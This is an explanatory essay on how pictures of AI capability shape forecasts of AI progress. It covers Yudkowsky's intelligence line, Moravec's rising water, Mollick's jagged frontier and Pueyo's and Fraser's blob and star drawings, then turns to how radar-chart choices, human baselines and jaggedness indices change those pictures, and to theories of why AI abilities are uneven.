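# Whether AI capability has a shape, and how pictures of intelligence affect predictions of AI progress

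## The main pictures of AI capability and what each predicts

AI capability means what an artificial intelligence system can do, and how well. Most of the systems discussed today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer. Their abilities are uneven, change from month to month, and are measured by many tests. To make sense of this, researchers and writers since the 1990s have pictured AI as water rising over hills, a point sliding along a line, a crooked fortress wall, a growing blob and a spiky star. These pictures lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks of a point on a line will expect AI to overtake people more or less all at once, while someone who thinks of a star may expect it to leave gaps that people have to fill, perhaps permanently.

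The drawings use some terms from AI testing. A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as a multiplication, a diagnosis or a press release. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, one of the best known, is a set of PhD-level questions that people can't answer by searching the web. Since a benchmark score means little by itself, testers compare it with a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline can be an average adult, an expert or a whole group, and the choice matters a lot because a system may beat the average adult but do much worse than the expert. ARC-AGI 3, a benchmark of gamelike puzzles that come without instructions, uses ordinary people as its baseline. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that an average, untrained person can solve every puzzle in it.

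A capability profile is a list of how well one system does on each of many tasks or abilities. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave an example in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of late 2024 answered around half of the PhD-level questions in the GPQA benchmark correctly, but struggled to determine whether two lines in an image crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old would be able to count the crossings within a year. Newer models score close to the maximum on GPQA. Jaggedness is how far a system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the pattern people expect of humans. The frontier is the boundary between the tasks AI does well enough and the tasks it does not.

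A picture of AI capability must leave out some information to fit a long capability profile and a human baseline on one page.

### The single line

The most drastic simplification reduces capability to one number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used to draw this picture in lectures, and he described it in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He began with the everyday scale, a horizontal line with "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. Then he drew the scale he thought mattered, on which mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, the last two side by side, and the line continues to the right without labels. He placed Einstein and the village idiot together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which makes their brains similar in design. He put the chimpanzee much further away from both.

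In a 2015 TED talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, described AI as moving along a single scale of intelligence. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes the talk at length. In Bostrom's account, AI starts at zero and reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work. It takes many more years to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach the village idiot. A few moments later it is past Ed Witten, the physicist Bostrom uses in place of Einstein. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom said. If he is right, people who wait to act until AI is about as clever as they are will have almost no time left.

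The second part of Tim Urban's two-part essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), published on his blog Wait But Why, turns the line into a staircase, with a higher quality of mind on each step. A chimp, a little below us, can get used to skyscrapers but can't grasp that people build them. A machine two steps above us would do things we couldn't understand even if it tried to explain them, and a machine near the top would be as far above us as we are above ants. Urban thought it quite possible that such a machine would arrive very shortly after the first news story about human-level AI.

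The drawings combine two separate ideas to explain the quick passage through the human range. The first is that the human stretch of the line is short. The second is that the point representing AI speeds up, because an AI that works on its own intelligence gets better at that work with each improvement. Urban relied on the second idea in a passage that Kottke (2015) highlighted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. Either idea alone could explain the quick passage, since a point moving at a steady speed crosses a short stretch fast, and an accelerating point can cross even a long one fast. Experts were less sure that the passage would be quick when Urban wrote. He reported a survey whose median answer gave only a 10% chance of moving from human-level AI to superintelligence within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty.

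Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) still uses the line. Its chart of rising computing power labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and the trend continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher. Toner called the chart's vertical axis her least favourite of all time, and saw the chart as the clearest example of someone expecting today's unevenness to go away.

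People objected to the line almost from the start. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw it at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged way off to the right. Yudkowsky had no reply at the time, but in the 2008 essay he put the disagreement down to a "cultural gap". He had read about planet-sized brains at the age of twelve, so he already pictured minds far to the right of Einstein. He admitted that this was generalising from fiction. His reply shows that there may be a lot of room above Einstein, but it doesn't establish the distance between Einstein and the village idiot, which was Hofstadter's complaint. Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first ran the essay, pointed out that the anatomical argument also puts Einstein next to the mouse, since mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. They also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity.

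Scott Alexander discussed the spacing in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Mice can't play chess, so "chess at the mouse level" hardly means anything, and he suggested that the worst human players may play about as badly as possible. If so, the human range on a line for chess starts at the far left and could be very long. He sees mental arithmetic as similar, because the brain unconsciously solves difficult equations in milliseconds, yet people struggle with sums. The width of the human range may therefore depend on the task. In that case each task needs its own line, and together the lines form a capability profile again.

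Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the general case in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single machine can be the best at everything. A decent reply is that a machine that beat every person on every dimension would be smarter than humans however the dimensions were weighted. Trade-offs don't rule out such a machine, because it only has to beat people and could still lose to a specialised machine on each dimension. But machines could overtake people on different dimensions at different times, and the reply gives no reason to expect those times to be close together. It therefore supports the possibility of machines smarter than humans, but a sudden jump past human level would need a separate argument.

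### Water over a landscape

An earlier picture already had many overtaking dates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described a "landscape of human competence" (Moravec (1997), in *The Great Flood*) with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess playing in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. The height of the land represents human competence and the height of the water represents computer performance, so computers outperform people at whatever is under water. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to rise over the lowlands half a century earlier, displacing human calculators and record clerks. It had since reached the foothills, and he expected that at the current rate it would cover the peaks within another half-century.

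This picture predicts that computers will match people at one skill after another, starting with the lowest-lying, in an order that has little to do with what people find hard. Moravec had already written in his 1988 book *Mind Children* (quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*) that it is comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Erdil (2024) gives two examples in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could do it in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, and computers did not match them at this until the 2010s.

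Readers can test a forecast of the order in which machines will gain abilities only if someone sets the heights of the hills beforehand. Moravec did label some hills in advance, which is more than most people who draw pictures of AI have done. The physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape for his book *Life 3.0* (2017) and singled out the design of AI itself. Once the water reaches that ground, machines can improve AI and so raise the water further. Progress in Tegmark's version therefore starts slowly and may end as it does in the staircase picture.

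Moravec's 1997 landscape shows machine capability as flat water and human ability as rugged land. He thought the potential of computers extends uniformly over all tasks, while people are strong at whatever long mattered for survival and weak at the rest. Most later drawings reverse this, making the human shape smooth and the AI shape rugged.

### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" dates from September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2023) reported an experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, one of the team, explained the picture in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post on his newsletter One Useful Thing. He compared AI's capability to an invisible fortress wall, with some towers jutting out into the countryside and other stretches folding back towards the castle.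 A task's distance from the centre represents its difficulty, and AI can do the tasks that lie inside the wall.

Toner showed an adapted version of Mollick's diagram, in which a dashed line runs through tasks that seem about equally difficult to people and the crooked wall is laid over it. Some of the tasks on the line fall well inside the wall, some right on it and some outside. Mollick's own example was a sonnet and a poem of exactly fifty words, which look about equally hard to write. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count, because it handles text in chunks that do not line up with words. Models that work through a problem before answering can get the count right.

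The wall picture mostly predicts that people will misjudge where the wall is, trusting AI with tasks just outside it and withholding tasks just inside. Mollick was also very confident that the wall would move outwards, and expected at least two companies to release a model stronger than GPT-4 within a year. The 2023 picture doesn't imply anything about the wall's later shape. According to Toner, the spikes could get spikier, the whole wall could expand evenly, or the hollows could fill in. She expects the unevenness to last, but says AI could still eventually beat people at most or all things. The jagged frontier alone therefore doesn't imply that AI will stay limited.

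On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted about a related phrase, "jagged intelligence". He called it "the word I came up with" for models that solve complex maths problems and then fail at something dumb. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper. Twenty minutes after that, Karpathy wrote that he was doubting himself and might have come across it. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), written for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recounts the exchange and concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase.

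Karpathy's examples, all from 2024, were a model's answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and GPT-4o's count of two r's in "barrier". None is a good guide to the models of late 2026. A 2026 Sana Labs interview with Mollick mentioned that ChatGPT now correctly counts the r's in "strawberry", the most famous test of this kind, and Mollick agreed that the frontier keeps changing.

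The two phrases mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. Mollick's wall describes tasks and how hard they look, while Karpathy was comparing AI with human minds. He wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same contrast in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), writing that one human skill often predicts similar skills, but an AI skill does not. Researchers could test this claim with data, which would be hard to do with Mollick's image of a fortress wall.

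### A blob, a star and a second star

In late 2025 the writer Tomas Pueyo posted on X a sketch of how the unevenness might end. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 essay by Alberto Romero in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes the sketch. A blue circle stands for human capability and stays the same throughout. In the early stages, with labels such as "AI is a fun toy", a small irregular pink blob sits inside the circle. The blob grows and puts out protrusions, some well beyond the blue edge. In the last stage, which Pueyo labelled "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do whatever people can), pink covers the circle and spreads far outside it.

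Romero pointed out that the label never fits an AI with uneven abilities. An AI that exactly matched people would be drawn as a pink circle on top of a blue one, and a blob with bumps never matches the circle. By the time the AI's weakest ability reaches human level, its others are far beyond it, so people go straight from laughing at AI's silly mistakes to being unable to imagine what it can do.

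Colin Fraser, a data scientist, answered with two drawings. In the first, human ability is still a circle, but AI is a star whose points extend far beyond the circle and whose notches cut deep into it. In the second, human ability is also a star, with its points in different places from AI's. Karpathy (2025) included the second drawing in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He liked it because it shows that human intelligence is jagged too, in its own way.

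Pueyo and Fraser both accept that AI is jagged, but they disagree about how fast its weakest abilities improve. Suppose abilities could be measured as numbers, with the human level at 1 for every kind of task, and AI is at 4 on its best task and 0.5 on its worst. If every ability quadruples, the best reaches 16 and the worst reaches 2. The ratio between them is still eight to one, but AI now beats people at everything, as in the blob drawing. If the worst ability stays at 0.5 while the best rises to 16, or even 1,000, AI never fully covers the human circle, as in the star drawing. AI covers the human shape when the smallest ratio of AI level to human level reaches 1, regardless of how long the spikes are. Neither drawing contains evidence about how fast the weakest abilities improve.

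Mollick discussed all three drawings in *The Shape of AI*, also in late 2025. He presented Pueyo's argument that being relatively bad at running a vending machine hardly matters if AI is still better at it than any human, but he questioned whether AI's weak spots would improve as fast as its strengths. For example, language models at the time did not learn new tasks permanently, and he thought this memory problem might be harder to fix than the companies expected. If so, very capable systems might never quite overlap with what people do, and AI and people would complement each other. He expected progress to come in sudden jumps as labs fixed one weakness at a time, with each jump leaving people new work at the edges of what AI can do. He described Fraser's pictures as conceptual drawings, and none of the three drawings provides measurements.

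### Romero's case that the picture decides the prediction

Romero's essay is the fullest attempt so far to explain why these pictures matter. He calls the prevailing story "gradual encroachment". In this story, people imagine human capability as a fixed territory, such as a fortress or a circle, and AI as an organism that slowly covers it. Chess is the model case. In little more than twenty years, chess computers went from machines that might one day solve the game by brute force to machines that no human can beat, or even help. He argues that the story matters because "our metaphors define what we think and thus what we predict", and predictions in turn determine how people act.

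Romero has two objections to Pueyo's blob. The first is that it shows human intelligence as a blue circle. He traces the circle to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which taught people to see intelligence as one thing that a person has more or less of. This account skips a step, because Spearman compared people with each other, and his result doesn't imply that people in general are equally good at everything, as a circle would require. Romero sees the human shape as full of points and notches, since people are superb at reading faces and handling objects but poor at probability and arithmetic. The shape looks round only to humans, and a bat would think them incompetent because they walk into walls in the dark.

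Others have made the same point. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, describes human arithmetic as a vast machine repurposed for the tiny job of shuffling digits. Even Yudkowsky, who drew everybody on a single line, wrote in 2008 that the brain needs its full power, trillions of synapses, to multiply two three-digit numbers. The idea was already implicit in Moravec's landscape of hills and lowlands.

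Romero also objects to the assumption that AI gets better at everything as it improves. On his reading of Fraser's first star, progress lengthens the points but leaves the notches roughly where they were. In his view, improving AI's strengths is trivial and fixing its weaknesses is hard. As evidence, he contrasted gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with failures at simple puzzles, including letter-counting. By late 2026 the letter-counting examples no longer hold, which counts against his argument that the notches stay put, though it doesn't show that every notch will fill.

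Human and AI abilities can be drawn as two overlapping stars, with points for strengths and notches for weaknesses. AI can replace people where both are strong, and help them where only AI is strong. People have to stay involved where only they are strong. Romero judged in December 2025 that outright replacement was rare, because most real jobs mix several of these regions.

He then considers how the star's growth might end, which Fraser had not drawn. In one ending, the points keep growing but the floor never reaches human level, perhaps because unreliability is built into current models and the field would have to rethink its methods. In the other, the core grows too, until the AI star covers the human one, which he calls a supernova. He takes this second ending seriously over years or decades, because human brains hardly change in fifty thousand years while developers improve AI systems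 every few months. He concedes that it is another version of Pueyo's picture.

That concession somewhat weakens his thesis. If metaphors fixed predictions, the star should have given him one future, but it gave him two, one of which is the blob's. Choosing between them requires a belief about how weak abilities grow, which he had to supply himself. The weaker claim that a picture makes some futures easier to think of than others still stands. Someone looking at Pueyo's circle has no reason to ask whether the gaps will close, because in the last stage they have. Someone looking at Fraser's first star might never think to ask whether the notches can fill. Experiments could test whether real readers are swayed this way, but the essay reports none.

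| Picture | Human ability | AI ability | What it invites people to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line or staircase | A short stretch, or one step | A point moving right or up | AI passes the whole human range quickly and keeps going |
| Rising water | Hills and lowlands | A flat, rising surface | Skills fall one by one, lowest ground first |
| Jagged frontier | A dashed line of tasks that look equally hard | A crooked, invisible wall | Surprises on both sides of a wall that moves outwards; final shape open |
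| Blob | A fixed circle | An irregular patch that grows in every direction | The gaps close, and AI ends up far beyond people |
| Star over a circle | A fixed circle | Long points with deep notches | AI is superhuman at some things and leaves lasting gaps |
| Two stars | A star | A star with its points elsewhere | Replacement where they overlap, division of labour elsewhere; ending open |

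## What the outline of a capability drawing depends on

A capability profile has no outline of its own, though the blob and the star give AI one. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) represents a profile as a mathematical function that gives each task a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model does on it. This amounts to a list of scores, possibly an infinitely long one, with no spikes or notches. Turning the list into a drawing involves several choices, each of which can change the outline without any change in the AI: which tasks to include, what order to put them in around the circle, how far from the centre each score should lie, and whose performance to draw as the smooth reference line.

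### The order of the axes

The closest thing to these drawings in ordinary statistics is the radar chart. It has one axis per task, all starting at the same centre and equally spaced, with each score marked as a distance along its axis. Straight lines join neighbouring marks. On a chart with six tasks the axes are 60 degrees apart, and each pair of neighbouring marks forms a triangle with the centre. Adding up the triangles gives the area of the whole figure:

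area = ½ · sin(60°) · Σ r(i) · r(i+1)

Here r(i) is the score on axis i, and the sum runs once around the circle, so the last product is the sixth score times the first.

Suppose a system scores 1 on three tasks and 0.2 on the other three, for an average of 0.6. If the three strong tasks sit side by side, the products of neighboring scores are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.2, which add up to 2.48. A perfect system's products would add up to 6, so the figure is a lopsided shape covering 41% of the full hexagon. If strong and weak tasks alternate, every product is 0.2 and the total is 1.2, so the figure is a three-pointed star covering 20%.

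The order of the tasks can also decide which of two systems looks bigger. A system that scores 0.55 on all six tasks makes a regular hexagon covering 30% of the full one, which is smaller than the blob but larger than the star. Feldman (2012) warned in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators* that moving the measures to different axes can reverse a ranking, or make one country's improvement over time look like a decline.

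The same effect occurs with real AI scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 an average score of 57% across ten mental abilities. The scores cover 37% of the full ten-sided figure when drawn in the paper's order, but other orders give between about 24% and 39%.

Han, McNutt and Isaacs (2026), in *On Defining Chart Type Boundaries*, explain that no order of a radar chart's axes is the right one, because the angle between two axes "carries no meaning". They contrast it with a radial line chart, where going around the circle usually means moving forward in time. The lines that join a radar chart's marks can also mislead, because they suggest that scores change gradually between one task and the next. In *Off the radar*, published in *Significance*, the social scientist Alexandre Morin-Chassé reorders a chart of Canadian graduate students in eight sectors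 of education. The chart changes from an eight-sided hat to a triangle when he swaps some of the sectors.

Designers can produce spikes on purpose by changing the order of the axes. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019) computed one order that puts the most similar axes next to each other, which gives smooth shapes, and another that puts the least similar axes together, which gives spiky shapes. Fifteen students then sorted small charts of this kind into groups. They were slightly more accurate with the spiky versions (a median score of 0.69 against 0.67), although most preferred the look of the smooth ones. A designer may therefore reasonably choose a spiky shape because it can make the chart easier to read.

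The order of points along an axis can be meaningful if whatever is plotted there has a natural order. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies that found unevenness across model size, reasoning effort and problem complexity, as well as across tasks. If a medium-sized model does worse than both a smaller and a larger one, the dip doesn't depend on how the results are drawn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) places tasks along a line, so that a gap in an AI's competence has a position and a width. Dhar and colleagues instead sort tasks by difficulty and look at how success falls as tasks get harder. This distinguishes a model that fails only the hardest tasks from one that fails only trivial ones, even if their averages are equal. Both approaches require someone to decide which tasks are neighbours or which are harder, and the jagged frontier showed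 that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to those decisions.

### The tasks and the scale

The choice of tasks affects a system's average score as well as the outline of a drawing. If one of the three strong tasks in the example is mathematics, and the chart's designer splits it into algebra, geometry and calculus, the system's average rises from 0.6 to 0.7 even though the system has learned nothing.

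*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) sets out three ways to pick the tasks. One is to use cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists have sorted these into about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to fit on one chart. But the categories come from the study of people, so they may miss skills that only machines have. Nobody has established, also, that an AI with a high score on a "memory" test will do well at work that needs memory.

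Practical skills, such as writing and coding, are easier for users to interpret, but there are so many that anyone who picks a manageable subset has to justify it. One American database lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. Any such list also goes out of date as jobs and schooling change. The remaining option is deployed impacts, the tasks for which people and companies actually use AI. Policymakers may care most about these, but such uses can be counted only after they happen, and a task that AI does badly may hardly appear because people have stopped using AI for it. Morris and colleagues recommend different lists for different audiences. That's sensible, but it means one model can have several profiles, which need not be equally jagged.

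The designer can also choose the scale of the radius. A score of 0.2 means 20% of the marks on some test, but the test doesn't determine how far from the centre to plot that score. If the designer plots the square root of each score, 0.2 becomes 0.45, and the area of the three-pointed star grows from 20% of the hexagon to 45%. The scale of the vertical axis on a progress graph is also the designer's choice.

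### Why people look round

Most of these drawings show people as round because they measure everything against people. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for testing AI on ten mental faculties. It proposes giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and recording the percentage of them that the AI beats on each faculty. On a chart of these percentages, the human median is at 50% on every axis, so it forms a perfect ring whatever people are like. The ring probably doesn't describe anyone in the sample, since hardly anyone is exactly average at all ten faculties.

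Romero's explanation in The Algorithmic Bridge draws on the zoologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the word *Umwelt* for the world as one kind of creature can perceive it and act in it. A tick's Umwelt consists of the smell of butyric acid, the warmth of mammalian blood, and hairiness. Romero argues that every creature's abilities look like a circle from inside its own Umwelt, and like a weird star "from the objective point of view of the universe".

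The first half of this is right. Suppose AI performs at twice the human level on three tasks and half the human level on three others. If human performance is the baseline, AI is a star whose points are four times as far from the center as its notches. If AI performance is the baseline, AI is a regular hexagon and people are the star, with the same four-to-one ratio. In this sense humans are jagged too, as in Fraser's drawing of two stars. The second half goes too far, because someone has to choose the tasks and the scale for a star just as much as for a circle.

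Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Because no single person is equally good at everything, they compare AI with a group of people. They count a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as the group.

AI's jaggedness is more than an illusion of perspective. The contrast Mitchell draws between human and AI skills in *Jagged Intelligence* doesn't depend on how a chart is arranged. If that contrast is correct, people can guess a colleague's weak spots from a few examples but can't do the same for an AI. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, agrees that humans are "jagged relative to each other" but worries about the unfamiliar pattern in AI. Institutions have no practice with someone who is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging why a person is asking. Keeping people as the baseline is also practical because, as Romero says, people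 built much of the world to suit their own abilities, and an AI that takes over human jobs has to work in that world.

Even so, the human baseline depends on which people are measured. On the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the human score is 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that the benchmark's technical paper implies an average of about 53%. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, which is below the first figure and far above the second. For the earlier ARC-AGI-1, the 98% listed as the "human panel" was one person's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes an April 2026 change of baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. Together with a change to the scoring cap, this raised scores by only half a percentage point, so the choice of baseline doesn't always matter much. The page also explains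 that "100% solvable by humans" means at least two people out of about ten beat each game, which doesn't imply that an average person could beat them all. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that human baselines in AI testing generally need to be more rigorous and better documented before claims of superhuman performance mean much.

### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues also propose a way to measure jaggedness without drawing anything. For each task i, they take the model's score x(i), subtract the human average μ(i), and divide by the human standard deviation σ(i), which is a measure of how much people differ from each other on that task. The result is a z-score. A z-score of +1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. They then clip it, so that anything beyond a limit C counts as C:

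z′(i) = max(−C, min(C, (x(i) − μ(i)) / σ(i)))

They suggest C = 3 as an example. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z′(i) − z̄′)² )

J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that is far worse than people at every task, by the same amount, counts as perfectly smooth. J can't exceed C.

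Morris and colleagues' worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest on which the human average is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of +1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, a z-score of −1.02. Together, these z-scores give a J of 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, for z-scores of +2.29 and +0.47, and J fell to 0.91. They interpret the 0.60 drop as Gemini becoming smoother. The newer model was also already above the human average on the puzzles, so a reported weakness can quickly become outdated.

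With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. Gemini's lead over people in maths grew slightly, which alone would have raised J. J fell only because the score on one puzzle benchmark rose from 41% to 75%.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect 15 on AIME gives a z-score of +2.50, and a perfect 100% on ARC-AGI-1 gives +1.57. A model that got every question right on both tests would therefore have a J of 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged. The two z-scores differ because the human scores leave different amounts of room at the top of each test.

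One more task could reverse the trend. Suppose both Gemini models scored two standard deviations below people on a third task. J would then be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, so Gemini would be becoming more jagged, because improving on only the other two tasks widens the gap between them and the third. The paper includes no such task, but one could plausibly exist.

Clipping can also hide a widening gap between a model's best and worst scores. Suppose its best z-score goes from 4 to 40 while its worst goes from −1 to 0. The gap grows from 5 to 40, but clipping at C = 3 reduces the best score to 3 both times, so J falls from 2 to 1.5. An AI with ever-longer spikes, which is what worries people who draw stars, could therefore look smoother every year. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile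 of human performance. That would give the limit a meaning but still hide any differences beyond it. As an alternative, they mention median-based measures, which are less sensitive to extreme scores.

The two human baselines don't match either. The AIME baseline comes from strong maths students who qualified for the exam, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The ARC baseline comes from *H-ARC*, in which LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people and put the average score between 55.9% and 68.9%. Most ordinary adults would presumably score close to zero on AIME. If they were the maths baseline, both Geminis would hit the limit of +3, and J would be 2.01 and 1.26. The trend would be the same, but the amount of jaggedness would be quite different.

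Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to future research. Their example is therefore poor evidence that AI is getting smoother. Coey wrote in May 2026 that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while the worst stays well below human level. He gives no measurements. The two claims don't strictly conflict, since Coey is talking about the extremes over all tasks and J measures the spread over the listed tasks.

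### Claims that hold after redrawing

A claim about AI's shape is worth arguing over if it stays true when someone else draws the chart. In the table, rescaling means stretching or squeezing any axis while keeping higher scores further out.

| Claim | New order of axes | Rescaled axes | New human baseline | New list of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system beats another on a named task | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
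| AI beats people on a named task | Holds | Holds | Can change | Holds |
| AI beats people on every task in the chart | Holds | Holds | Can change | Can change |
| The scores are widely spread (J) | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| The figure is large, round or has many spikes | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Rank on a task is the safest claim. The spread of scores is usable if it is reported with the tasks, the scale and the baseline. Even without a drawing, a summary of the scores still depends on choices such as how to average them. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averaged GPT-5's ten ability scores with a rule that penalises imbalance and got about 24%, while an ordinary average gives nearly 60%.

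The claim in Pueyo's blob drawing that AI will cover the human circle does not depend on the drawing's exact outline. If AI is at or above the human level on every axis, its figure contains the human figure whatever the order or scale of the axes. The claim is therefore a real prediction once someone names the tasks and the people. "AI covers 90% of the circle" is not, because the percentage is an area, which changes with the order and scale of the axes. Full coverage is easier to refute than to establish, since a single task on which people are still better refutes it, however many other tasks are added to the chart.

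## Theories of why AI abilities are uneven and whether they will stay so

AI can match the full range of human abilities only if its weakest abilities catch up, and whether they will depends on why they are weak. In her October 2025 talk, Toner suggested four reasons: some tasks are hard to check, some depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a chat window, some involve opponents, and some need a body. Theorists have since focused most on how hard tasks are to check, and two papers from 2026 examine how training itself changes a model's abilities.

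### Tasks that a model can practise

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, which gives it some ability at almost anything people write about. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works very well for maths and code, because a program can check an answer or run a test. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later. Toner also gave the example of planning a child's summer, which is hard to score even though it isn't intellectually demanding. A parent has to consider camps of different lengths, reviews and friends' plans.

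Karpathy's November 2025 post *Verifiability* lists three conditions for a model to practise a task this way. The model must be able to start the task afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. He argues that in the 1980s the best clue to whether a computer could take over a job was whether someone could write exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that the best clue now is whether someone can check the result. On tasks that models can't practise this way, they have to improve through imitation or what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization".

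In April 2026, Karpathy added the labs' priorities to his explanation. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) attributed jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Karpathy thought OpenAI's models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mainly because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess games to the training data, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. As an example of a task the labs had not focused on, he said that models that could rework 100,000 lines of code might still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away because it was so close. The labs may have fixed this since, as they had already patched the famous "strawberry" question.

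Adding the condition that labs care about a task makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Its defenders can explain weakness at a checkable task by saying that labs didn't care about it, and improvement at an uncheckable task by saying that someone found data for it. The theory can't predict anything without information about what went into training, and Karpathy himself complains that the models come without a manual.

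### The gap between practice and the real thing

Practice also has to resemble the real task. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, takes this idea from robotics, where engineers call the difference between a simulation and the real world the "sim-to-real gap". The robotics company Figure taught virtual robots to walk, giving them years' worth of practice in a few hours, and a real robot could then walk without any adjustments. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned purely by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly. Unlike a floor, a hammer moves and pushes back on the hand, and a small mistake in the simulated friction can teach a technique that works only in the simulation.

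Lee thinks the same gap explains which office jobs AI has changed. A program that plays Go against itself practises under the same rules as a real match. Programming languages also have precise rules, and so does Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. By November 2026, AI had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and programmers increasingly described the code they wanted instead of writing it. Lawyers, architects and salespeople were also using AI, but it didn't seem close to transforming their work. Their jobs involve other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doesn't expect the massive disruption of other professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

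The need to reset explains why some tasks are hard to train on even though their results are easy to check. In Karpathy's terms, a sale is easy to reward, because checking whether a customer bought something is as easy as checking a sum. But it is hard to reset, because a salesperson can't try the same pitch a thousand times on the same customer, and a simulated customer may accept pitches that a real one would reject.

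The claim about simulating people is the weakest step in the argument. Language models have learned from a large record of how people write to each other, so they may well imitate a customer or an opposing lawyer better than a physics program simulates a hammer. Even if they can't, the lack of a good simulation makes learning slow rather than impossible. Lee mentions two alternatives for robots. Companies can pay people to demonstrate a task, or they can send out a robot that doesn't work very well yet and let it learn from its mistakes. Both are slower and more expensive than simulation.

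### Context, opponents and physical work

A model can also fail at a task because it lacks information about the circumstances. Programmers can easily supply this information, since a codebase is text that they can copy into the model's context window, the text a model can take in at once. Toner contrasted this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University, which involves several awkward websites and partly outdated guidance documents. The colleague also has to know which people can approve an exception, and whether to phone or email them. Toner predicted that an AI system built to handle all this for Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for another university.

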